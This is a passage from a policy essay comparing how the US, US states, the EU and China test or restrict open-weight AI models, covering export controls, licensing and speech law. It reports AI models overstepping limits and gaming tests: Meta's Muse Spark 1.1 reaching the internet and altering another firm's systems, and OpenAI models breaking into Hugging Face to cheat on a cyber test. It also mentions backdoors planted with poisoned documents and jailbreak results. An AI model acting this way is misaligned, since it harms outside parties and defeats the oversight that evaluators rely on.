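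Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to look safe on the test, but developers then don't know what standard they must meet, and outsiders can't criticise a threshold that is too high or too low.

A bad result can lead to anything from a published warning to a ban. In between, a regulator might delay the release, require changes and a second test, or allow the developer to offer the model only through its own service, with the weights kept private. The rules also have to cover what happens if the testers run out of time. An understaffed institute will let dangerous models through if developers may publish at that point, and will hold up harmless ones if they have to wait.

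| Regime | Models covered | Who tests | Testers' access | Threshold | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities | Federal agencies | The model, for up to 30 days | Classified cyber benchmark | No power in the order to block release |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations, open or closed | The developer | Its own model | The developer's own | Fines for breaking its own published rules |
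| EU, systemic-risk models | Presumed above 10^25 operations, open or closed | The developer; the Commission if it chooses | Can include source code | The developer's, open to challenge | Changes, restriction or withdrawal |
| China, generative AI services | Services offered to the public in mainland China | The developer or a hired tester, with official review | The service | Mostly about content | The service may not launch |

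### The federal framework and its exemption

President Trump signed the order behind the American framework, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary programme for models that reach a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach the threshold. Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, which the government helps to select. The order does not mention open weights, and it states that the section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The benchmark does not cover biology, where a release that cannot be undone might do the most harm.

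Officials presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August, but news reports disagreed about which open models were exempt. The Straits Times described an exemption for Chinese models, while *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described one for American models. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the clearest account, based on several people briefed on the White House meetings. They said the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That definition would exclude every open model regardless of country, so the other two reports each seem to have described only part of the exemption. Nobody outside the government and the invited companies can check this, because the White House has kept the framework private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains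 hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unreleased in September.

The exemption for open models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported the day after the meeting that officials were considering adding open models to the framework. Xinhua also expected that open models might face review after a leap in capability. As far as is publicly known, officials have not made that change.

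One explanation for the exemption is that the framework depends on companies' cooperation. A lobbyist told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for models like Kimi K3 (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). This makes sense for Chinese models but not for American ones. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gives an example in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the reported definition, version 1.1 might be eligible for government testing, but 1.2 would be exempt even though Meta could not switch it off as it could 1.1.

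The exemption could also hurt the companies it spares. Fortune (2026) found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model at all, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Participation may not be entirely voluntary for the closed developers either. MacCarthy calls the programme "voluntary in name only" because the government could impose export controls on a company that refused. It had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, as Kahn (2026) notes in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

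### Testers without a director, and a pact among companies

In the spring, the government seemed to be expanding its testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements under which Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test powerful models. But by November, Associated Press found, CAISI, the institute that had helped test Kimi K3, had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. That might bring the institute more money and influence, or make a politically awkward test result harder to publish.

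In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that relies on what he called "tremendous self-policing". The first dates for carrying it out came in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

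The August framework left out open-weight models, although several of the signatories, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, publish them. An auditor could examine those models before release. However, one stated purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and a company can monitor for this only while the model runs on machines it controls. The Associated Press reports that the government hasn't said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises.

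### What the states require

California came close to adopting a much stricter regime in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required yearly independent audits from 2026. Open-weight developers worried most about other people's changes to their models. A modified copy would have remained the original developer's responsibility unless the person modifying it spent at least $10 million, and removing safeguards costs far less than that. The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down. Legislators limited this requirement to copies the developer controlled, because otherwise no open-weight model could have complied.

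SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same 10^26 threshold and mainly requires transparency. A developer must publish a report on a new model's intended uses and limits before or when it releases the model. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, which clearly covers publishing the weights.

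SB 53 does not require a model to pass any test. A large developer could set a high threshold, report honestly that its open-weight model fell just below it, and release the model. Outsiders would at least know what the threshold was. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but this will work badly for downloaded models because developers can report only the incidents they hear about.

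New York also softened its RAISE Act. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The act takes effect in January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers.

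Another California bill, SB 813, would have rewarded certification rather than requiring it. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have had private bodies approved by the attorney general certify models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This might attract large companies that fear lawsuits, but it offers little to an open-weight developer that has few assets or is outside the jurisdiction of American courts. Developers might also choose the most lenient certifier.

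Congress could override some of this. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws. A Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would instead require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. Those who released a system without taking part would face fines of at least a million dollars a day.

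### The European Union's exemption for open source

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It exempts open-source developers from this requirement, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to get separate permission. Kimi K3 probably does not qualify because of its licence terms for large hosts.

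The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities warrant it. Open and closed models then have the same duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. For an open model, protection against theft matters mainly before release, because anyone can download the weights afterwards.

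These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk. Its access for an evaluation may include the source code. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

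This is the strongest set of powers in any of the regimes, and it applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market. But a developer doesn't have to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and a recall order can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, so the Commission would have to act in the days or weeks between learning of a danger and the release. A voluntary code of practice helps a little, because companies that sign it agree to send the Commission a report on a systemic-risk model by the time they release it.

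The rules also leave a gap for modified models. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model trained with 10^25. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold sensibly spares thousands of small businesses, but the original developer then has to anticipate hostile modification, because the Act will rarely require anyone else to.

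### China tests mainly for content

China requires tests, although mostly for different dangers. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering them to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers must, among other things, ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

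The forbidden answers include threats to state power, discrimination and violations of privacy. The test is not designed to measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, before or after fine-tuning. The rules also exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China, so publishing weights for download does not by itself trigger them. Non-binding official guidance goes further than these rules. In a governance framework issued in September 2025, a Chinese standards body warned that open-source models can spread their flaws to the products built on them and help criminals train harmful models.

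Chinese developers therefore face mandatory testing at home, but this testing gives other countries very little information about how dangerous the published weights might be.

### Proposals for something stronger

Anthropic proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, which would close the gap between open and closed models that the August framework created. MacCarthy wants the same coverage and is more explicit about what should happen when a model fails. Distributing it should be illegal, and hosting sites and cloud companies would have to enforce this. He also answers the common objection that testing an open model is pointless when people can strip out its safeguards in minutes. People can remove safeguards from closed models too, he says, so the possibility of removal is no reason to release open models without them.

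That reply isn't very convincing, since a closed developer can still notice the abuse and close the account. A better one is that a worst-case fine-tuning test, like OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, doesn't rely on the safeguards. What the regime is trying to prevent also matters. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a 2025 CAISI test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests after common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. This result is weak evidence of what a determined attacker can get from an open-weight model, because he can retrain any such model. But an honest company that builds an agent on the model cares a lot about resistance to hijacking, and in the same study OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

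The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, proposes giving the leading American laboratories the protection they want from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The laboratories could then work together against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The public would get American alternatives to Qwen and DeepSeek, and companies would have a reason to accept testing.

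A laboratory that makes its money from closed models might be happy to fail a safety test. It could submit a model that was obviously too dangerous, keep the antitrust protection and publish nothing. One remedy would be to end the protection unless the company released a suitable model by the deadline. That model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal the company's secrets. The institute argues that such models exist but concedes that the range may be narrow.

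### Releasing a model in stages

In *Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) proposes tiers of openness based on how much safety the developer has demonstrated. Government institutes would work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to set risk thresholds and testing methods. Most models could still be freely downloadable. If a model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download its weights, through an application process similar to the one for medical records in UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them access to the weights.

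A developer can also open the tiers of access one at a time. It might start with outside testers, go on to vetted researchers and companies that defend networks, then offer the model to everyone through its own service, and publish the weights last. The hosted stage is especially useful because the developer can still see attempts at misuse and withdraw the model. But staging only delays the release unless the developer has a rule for what would stop it. Several companies already follow part of this process. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service for 11 days before it published the weights, but it did not say what findings would have stopped it from publishing them.

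OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published a small version in February and larger ones in May and August, then released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay was easy to manage because hardly anyone else had a comparable model. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

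The leak shows why a tier that hands over the weights is much weaker than one that doesn't. If 500 approved researchers each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Sandboxes avoid this risk but limit what researchers can do and cost money to run. CFG acknowledges the cost and accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. Supporters of open models may find that hard to accept, but a system that eventually approves every model would provide little protection.

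### Costs, queues and capture

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, says any agency for testing AI would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the American state offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues. He predicts long waits for approval and rules that only large companies can afford. Amodei replies that the regulations Anthropic has favoured often exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models.

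The exemption for less advanced models suits open weights best. Exempting companies with low revenue from paperwork is reasonable, but a dangerous model from a small company does as much harm as one from a large company, and neither can recall it. To limit costs, a regulator could screen every model and test only the strongest in depth. If screening costs $10,000 per model, a full test costs $1 million, and five of a hundred releases need the full test, the total is $6 million, compared with $100 million for fully testing them all. Public money could cover most of the cost for startups. The screening would have to send doubtful cases to the full test, since a model that wrongly passes gets no further test.

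Staffing largely determines whether queues form. If four models arrive each month and the institute can test two, 24 will be waiting after a year. A budget of 10 million dollars makes such a backlog a realistic worry in the United States, but that is at least as strong a reason to expand the institute as to oppose testing.

Kahn answers Sacks on regulatory capture by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but the public is still better off with the rules. The comparison is fair but limited, because restaurants don't usually help write the health code for a rival type of restaurant. Closed laboratories could shape an AI test in ways that look neutral. For instance, a requirement that developers be able to switch off every copy of a model would fail all open-weight models without measuring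 anything about them. The best protection is a public threshold that applies to both kinds of model, with reasons given for any difference. The current American framework is secret, which makes capture harder to detect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

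Officials also worry that AI will outpace regulation. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference in August that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of completing the process. That would be true of a statute that listed specific test questions. A law can instead set the rules that last, such as who has access and what happens after a failure, and let testers revise the questions as models improve. The June order already does this with its benchmark.

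### Developers abroad and tests that change nothing

Sacks also objects that China won't adopt the same constraints. A government can't make a foreign company submit to a test, but it can make testing a condition of doing business in its market, as MacCarthy suggests. A congressional report from November, discussed in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), found that 60% of the American requests passing through the marketplace OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Moonshot and its competitors would lose a lot of potential customers by refusing to be tested, although they earn much less from customers who run the weights themselves.

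Denying market access to untested models does not stop a criminal from downloading one. MacCarthy thinks that a ban on failed models would drive them underground, where ordinary users wouldn't go, and that cooperation with China could deal with much of the remaining risk. A ban could plausibly keep ordinary users away, but they aren't the people such a test is mainly meant to stop. Cooperation would do more, because a Chinese test before release could keep the weights from getting out at all. The two governments could agree on a short list of cyber and biological tests without agreeing about political content.

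Even a foreign developer that cooperates fully might miss some dangers. The Manhattan Institute reports research by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in a language model. Testers who don't know the trigger may never activate the backdoor, though the Manhattan Institute notes that there is no public evidence of a state-planted one in a Chinese model. The congressional report also cautions that ordinary security evaluations might miss problems. Uren finds this a bit vague, since it is true of any AI system, and thinks companies should take precautions wherever a model comes from. Government testing can't replace precautions by users such as DoorDash, the delivery company, which told the committees that it treats all model output as untrusted.

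MacCarthy says a compulsory review is ineffective unless failed models are banned, but even a result with no legal force can be useful if people see it. After the British and American institutes published their results for Kimi K3, hosting companies could have decided to monitor the model more closely, and network defenders knew what to expect four days before the weights were released. A voluntary regime depends almost entirely on people seeing the results. The federal framework loses most of this benefit because its benchmark is classified, its rules are private, and the government's main public tester has stopped publishing.

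## What a broad restriction would achieve and cost

There is a serious case for a general ban on open weights, though hardly anyone in the July dispute defended one. A testing regime works only if somebody runs a good test and acts on the result before the weights are public, and a broad restriction relies on this much less.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, tests miss some dangerous abilities, and no safeguard built into the weights has yet held up against determined fine-tuning. These problems are worse in combination. The permanence of releases wouldn't matter if tests caught every dangerous model, but because they don't, a government that keeps approving releases will probably make a mistake it can't correct.

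Suppose tests catch 90% of dangerous models, and developers submit ten such models over several years. The chance of catching all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through. Missing one is enough to make a dangerous model widely available, because anyone can copy it once it is released.

Mistaken restrictions are easier to fix than mistaken releases. If a government holds back a harmless model, the developer can still publish the same weights a year later. The strongest version of the proposal is therefore a temporary ban on publishing models above a certain threshold, lasting until safeguards improve or defenders have had time to prepare. The threshold could be based on model size or training compute, which regulators can check without testing for dangerous abilities.

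But this reasoning holds only if the restriction stops all ten models. If a developer it doesn't cover publishes an equally dangerous one, the restriction has only delayed the danger until that release. So its value depends mostly on whom it covers, which varies a lot among the measures people call a "ban".

### Bans on publication and bans on use

A government could forbid developers to publish models above a set level of capability. The ban would be fairly easy to enforce at home, because few companies can train such models and regulators know who they are. It would not cover copies people have already downloaded or any foreign releases. The gap is large for the United States, because the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories, as the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* notes. An American ban would deny attackers a more capable model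 only if an American developer was about to publish one better than the Chinese models.

Under a licensing system, an agency would decide whether each model could be published. Licensing amounts to mandatory testing if the agency approves every model that passes its tests, and to a ban with exceptions if it refuses by default. It has the same gaps as a ban on publication and needs more staff, but it can allow harmless models to be published.

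In July, American officials were mainly discussing a different measure that would forbid American firms to use or host Chinese models. It could protect those firms from hidden backdoors or punish the copying of American models. It would do little against misuse, since criminals would ignore it. The government could easily enforce it against Amazon or Microsoft, but not against a company running a model in its own server room. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a modified version hosted in Europe. Such cases would be common, since about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asked whether a ban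 on open-weight models could be implemented at all.

Washington had not imposed a general ban as of October 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported then that the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation, and had instead responded with measures that included procurement bans. A government can enforce those easily because it controls its own purchases. On 17 November, Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* still described limits on Chinese open-weight models as something policymakers had discussed.

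### Export controls

An export control requires a licence before a company sends a technology abroad or gives foreigners access to it. The United States first issued one for model weights in January 2025, in a regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that it covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but not open-weight ones. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that this gave foreign developers using American chips a reason to publish their weights, since doing so would exempt them from the control. A rule meant to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands could therefore have encouraged developers to release them publicly. It did not have this effect because the government never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*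 (2026).

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two closed models, sending Anthropic an unpublished letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable came back on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

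The order took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. An equivalent letter to Moonshot about Kimi K3 would not affect the copies people already have. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work after developers publish a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The clearest is the supply of advanced chips, which Chinese developers need to train the next model. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export chips to data centres, anywhere in the world, that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Singh cites an estimate that such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

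Chip controls could make future Chinese models weaker, whether open or closed, but they do nothing about K3. Some restricted chips also get through. A former OpenAI researcher claimed on social media in November that Moonshot, DeepSeek and two other companies had trained their latest models on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China. Nobody has publicly confirmed this, but if he is right, the controls did not stop even their main targets from using the chips.

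Applying export controls directly to American open-weight models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model. Just Security says this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

### China's draft controls

Unlike the American government, the Chinese government can stop Moonshot or Alibaba from publishing their models, and it may be preparing to do so. In July, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, highlighted a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release. Days later, however, President Xi Jinping called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" in a speech in Shanghai.

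On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. A developer would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that had at least 2 trillion weights, took at least 10^26 operations to train, or ranked in the global top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds that no released Chinese model is estimated to have reached the compute threshold, but that four, including Kimi K3, exceed the size threshold. A developer could avoid the size threshold by building a slightly smaller model.

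The draft would also prohibit some exports outright. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, these include AI systems with high success rates at running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from isolated test environments or copying themselves. This comes close to a ban on publishing models above a certain level of cyber capability. His summary of the prohibited AI technologies doesn't mention biological weapons.

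The proposal may still change very little. It exempts anything already public, which gives developers a reason to release models sooner. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source exports could get automatic licences. Colville thinks the key question is whether the rules will be paperwork or a real means of control. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, had already described a plan in which developers could freely publish basic models, officials would review the most advanced ones, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

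These plans weaken the argument that restriction is pointless because China will always publish its models. If both governments held back models with the most dangerous abilities, attackers would have far fewer alternatives. But the effectiveness of an American restriction adopted now would depend on a Chinese policy that is only a draft.

### Whether model weights are speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means forbidding people to publish something or requiring them to get permission first. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

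Weights are a harder case because nobody can read them the way programmers read code. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Although they are looking for lawful ways to constrain dangerous AI, they still classify a restriction on releasing open models as an administrative prior restraint. They also think the First Amendment likely protects text people write with a language model, so a ban could interfere with speech even if the weights themselves aren't speech.

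In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that choosing training data and setting a model's limits are editorial decisions like those of a publisher. This is a good argument against banning models for their political opinions, but a less convincing one against a rule about cyberattacks, because breaking into a hospital's computers isn't speech even if the instructions came from a model.

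Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, requiring the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt court ruling. If courts applied these rules to weights, a testing agency couldn't simply leave an application in a queue, and the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous.

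Officials also need a statute that authorizes them to act. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the June order, arguing partly that it exceeded the Commerce Department's authority, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The government could avoid this objection by getting a new law from Congress, but that would take much longer than issuing an order by letter.

### What users would lose

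The harm a broad restriction would do depends on how much people rely on the models it would remove. The National Law Review reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter in mid-2026, and that people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times. Neither figure directly measures reliance. OpenRouter serves developers who shop around between models, and its data leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. One user can also download a model many times. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, sensibly advise policymakers to find out how people use Chinese models before acting.

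A ban on Chinese models would also hurt startups. In July, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products. The survey covered only Y Combinator's own network, and some of those founders may use American models. Even so, a ban would force many small companies to switch to a weaker open model or a more expensive closed one, while their foreign competitors could keep using the Chinese models.

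Dean Ball, a critic of open weights, fears that free models will destroy the investment needed to build better ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this can't happen if the best models remain much more valuable than the free ones, because customers will keep paying for the best ones. That is mostly right, though cheap models could still take enough routine business from closed laboratories to leave them with less money for research.

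A restriction on American open models could also send foreign users to Chinese ones, as Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* warns. The June order provides a little evidence of this. Lawfare reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders, while a Japanese laboratory promoted its own model as safe from export controls. The order gave Z.AI a convincing sales pitch, though it can't have caused the development of GLM-5.2, which must have taken months to train.

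A broad restriction would probably also concentrate power. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that an open-weight model is the only kind a user can really own, and that the same openness makes it impossible to keep criminals from using it. In June, companies that depended on Fable, a model they did not own, lost access for almost three weeks because of a dispute they had no part in.

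### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI later said that its own models had carried out the attack while it was evaluating them in a research environment. According to OpenAI, the models reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, and broke in to cheat on it.

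Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated the incident by using language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. This meant sending the models the attacker's real commands. The company first tried leading models through commercial services, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It says that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days and that no stolen credentials left its systems.

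Fortune (2026) credits GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack too, but Hugging Face credits it only with the later analysis. The open-weight model made the investigation faster but did not stop the break-in.

The case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct defenders in a hurry, and that a capable open-weight model can solve this problem. It also counts against a ban on using Chinese models, which would have prevented an American company under attack from using the tool that worked. And since OpenAI is mostly a closed developer, the attack shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent every disaster.

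But we can't tell from one case whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. Criminals can run GLM-5.2 too, and their use of it gets much less publicity. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, had an unusual amount of expertise and computing power. A closed provider could also give investigators a version with fewer restrictions, if they had applied before the attack. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an incident.

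### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

A better model helps both attackers and maintainers find flaws in software, and who gains more depends largely on whether anyone fixes them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Its maintainers find and fix 90, and attackers find half of the remaining ten, which gives them five ways in. Suppose both sides then get a better model, so that the maintainers fix 98 flaws and attackers find 90% of the remaining two, or 1.8 on average. The program is now safer, even though attackers find a much larger share of the flaws that remain.

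Now suppose the same program runs on old hospital equipment that nobody updates. Attackers used to find 50 of the 100 flaws and now find 90. The new model has made the hospital much less safe, and the hospital can't benefit from the open release because it has no one to use the model. The example uses invented numbers and treats the two sides' searches as independent, but it shows how open weights can help a well-run software company and hurt the customers who are slowest to update.

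Fixes also take time to reach users, and attackers can study them in the meantime, as Epoch AI's Firefox test with GLM-5.3 showed. So open weights may favour attackers for the first months after a release and defenders later. This is a stronger reason for a limited delay of the kind Toner supports than for a permanent ban with exceptions for vetted defenders. Cyber defenders include thousands of small companies and volunteer programmers, and a vetting process would miss many of them.

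### Attack and defence in biology

People can't be protected from a new virus as quickly as software can be patched. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei argues that a sufficiently capable model might let people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. The vaccines arrived unusually fast, but many people still died waiting for them.

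The best-supported part of Amodei's argument is that defence is slow. The evidence about attackers is weaker. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) says that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all reported that their models often exceeded human experts in biological knowledge. But laboratory work also takes practical skill, and the largest public trial with novices couldn't establish whether models helped them. Amodei presents the asymmetry between attack and defence as a worry and says that testing should settle it.

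If he is right, restriction would hinder defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. The people who design vaccines mostly work for universities, companies and governments, so a developer could check who they are and give them access without publishing the weights. Some harmless research would still suffer, especially in poorer countries. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that American export rules meant to prevent biological weapons may be increasing the risk, so even a narrow restriction needs careful drafting.

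The case for holding back weights is therefore much stronger for models with dangerous biological abilities than for open-weight models in general. A rule limited to those models would need a way to identify them, which again means testing. A government that doesn't trust the tests could use a cruder rule, such as a limit on the amount of virology in the training data, and accept that it will hold back some harmless models.

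### The four approaches compared

The table compares the approaches as an American government could apply them today, without an agreement with China.

| | Broad restriction | Mandatory testing | Voluntary testing | Harm-based law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Acts before release, but needs legal authority and may face lawsuits | Acts before release, but needs a law and trained testers | Can start at once | Usually acts after harm, often years later |
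| Reversibility | Developers can publish withheld weights later | Developers can retest a failed model, but nobody can recall one that wrongly passed | Nobody can recall a dangerous release | Courts can punish misuse but not recall the model |
| Coverage of foreign models | Reaches firms that use or host them, not private downloads | Reaches developers that want access to the market | Reaches willing developers; others only after release | Reaches users within the country, whatever model they use |
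| Cost | High for startups, researchers and competition | Moderate, if weaker models are exempt | Low | Low for lawful users, high for victims of the first attacks |
| Dependence on good tests | Low if based on country or size, high if based on capability | Very high | High | Low |
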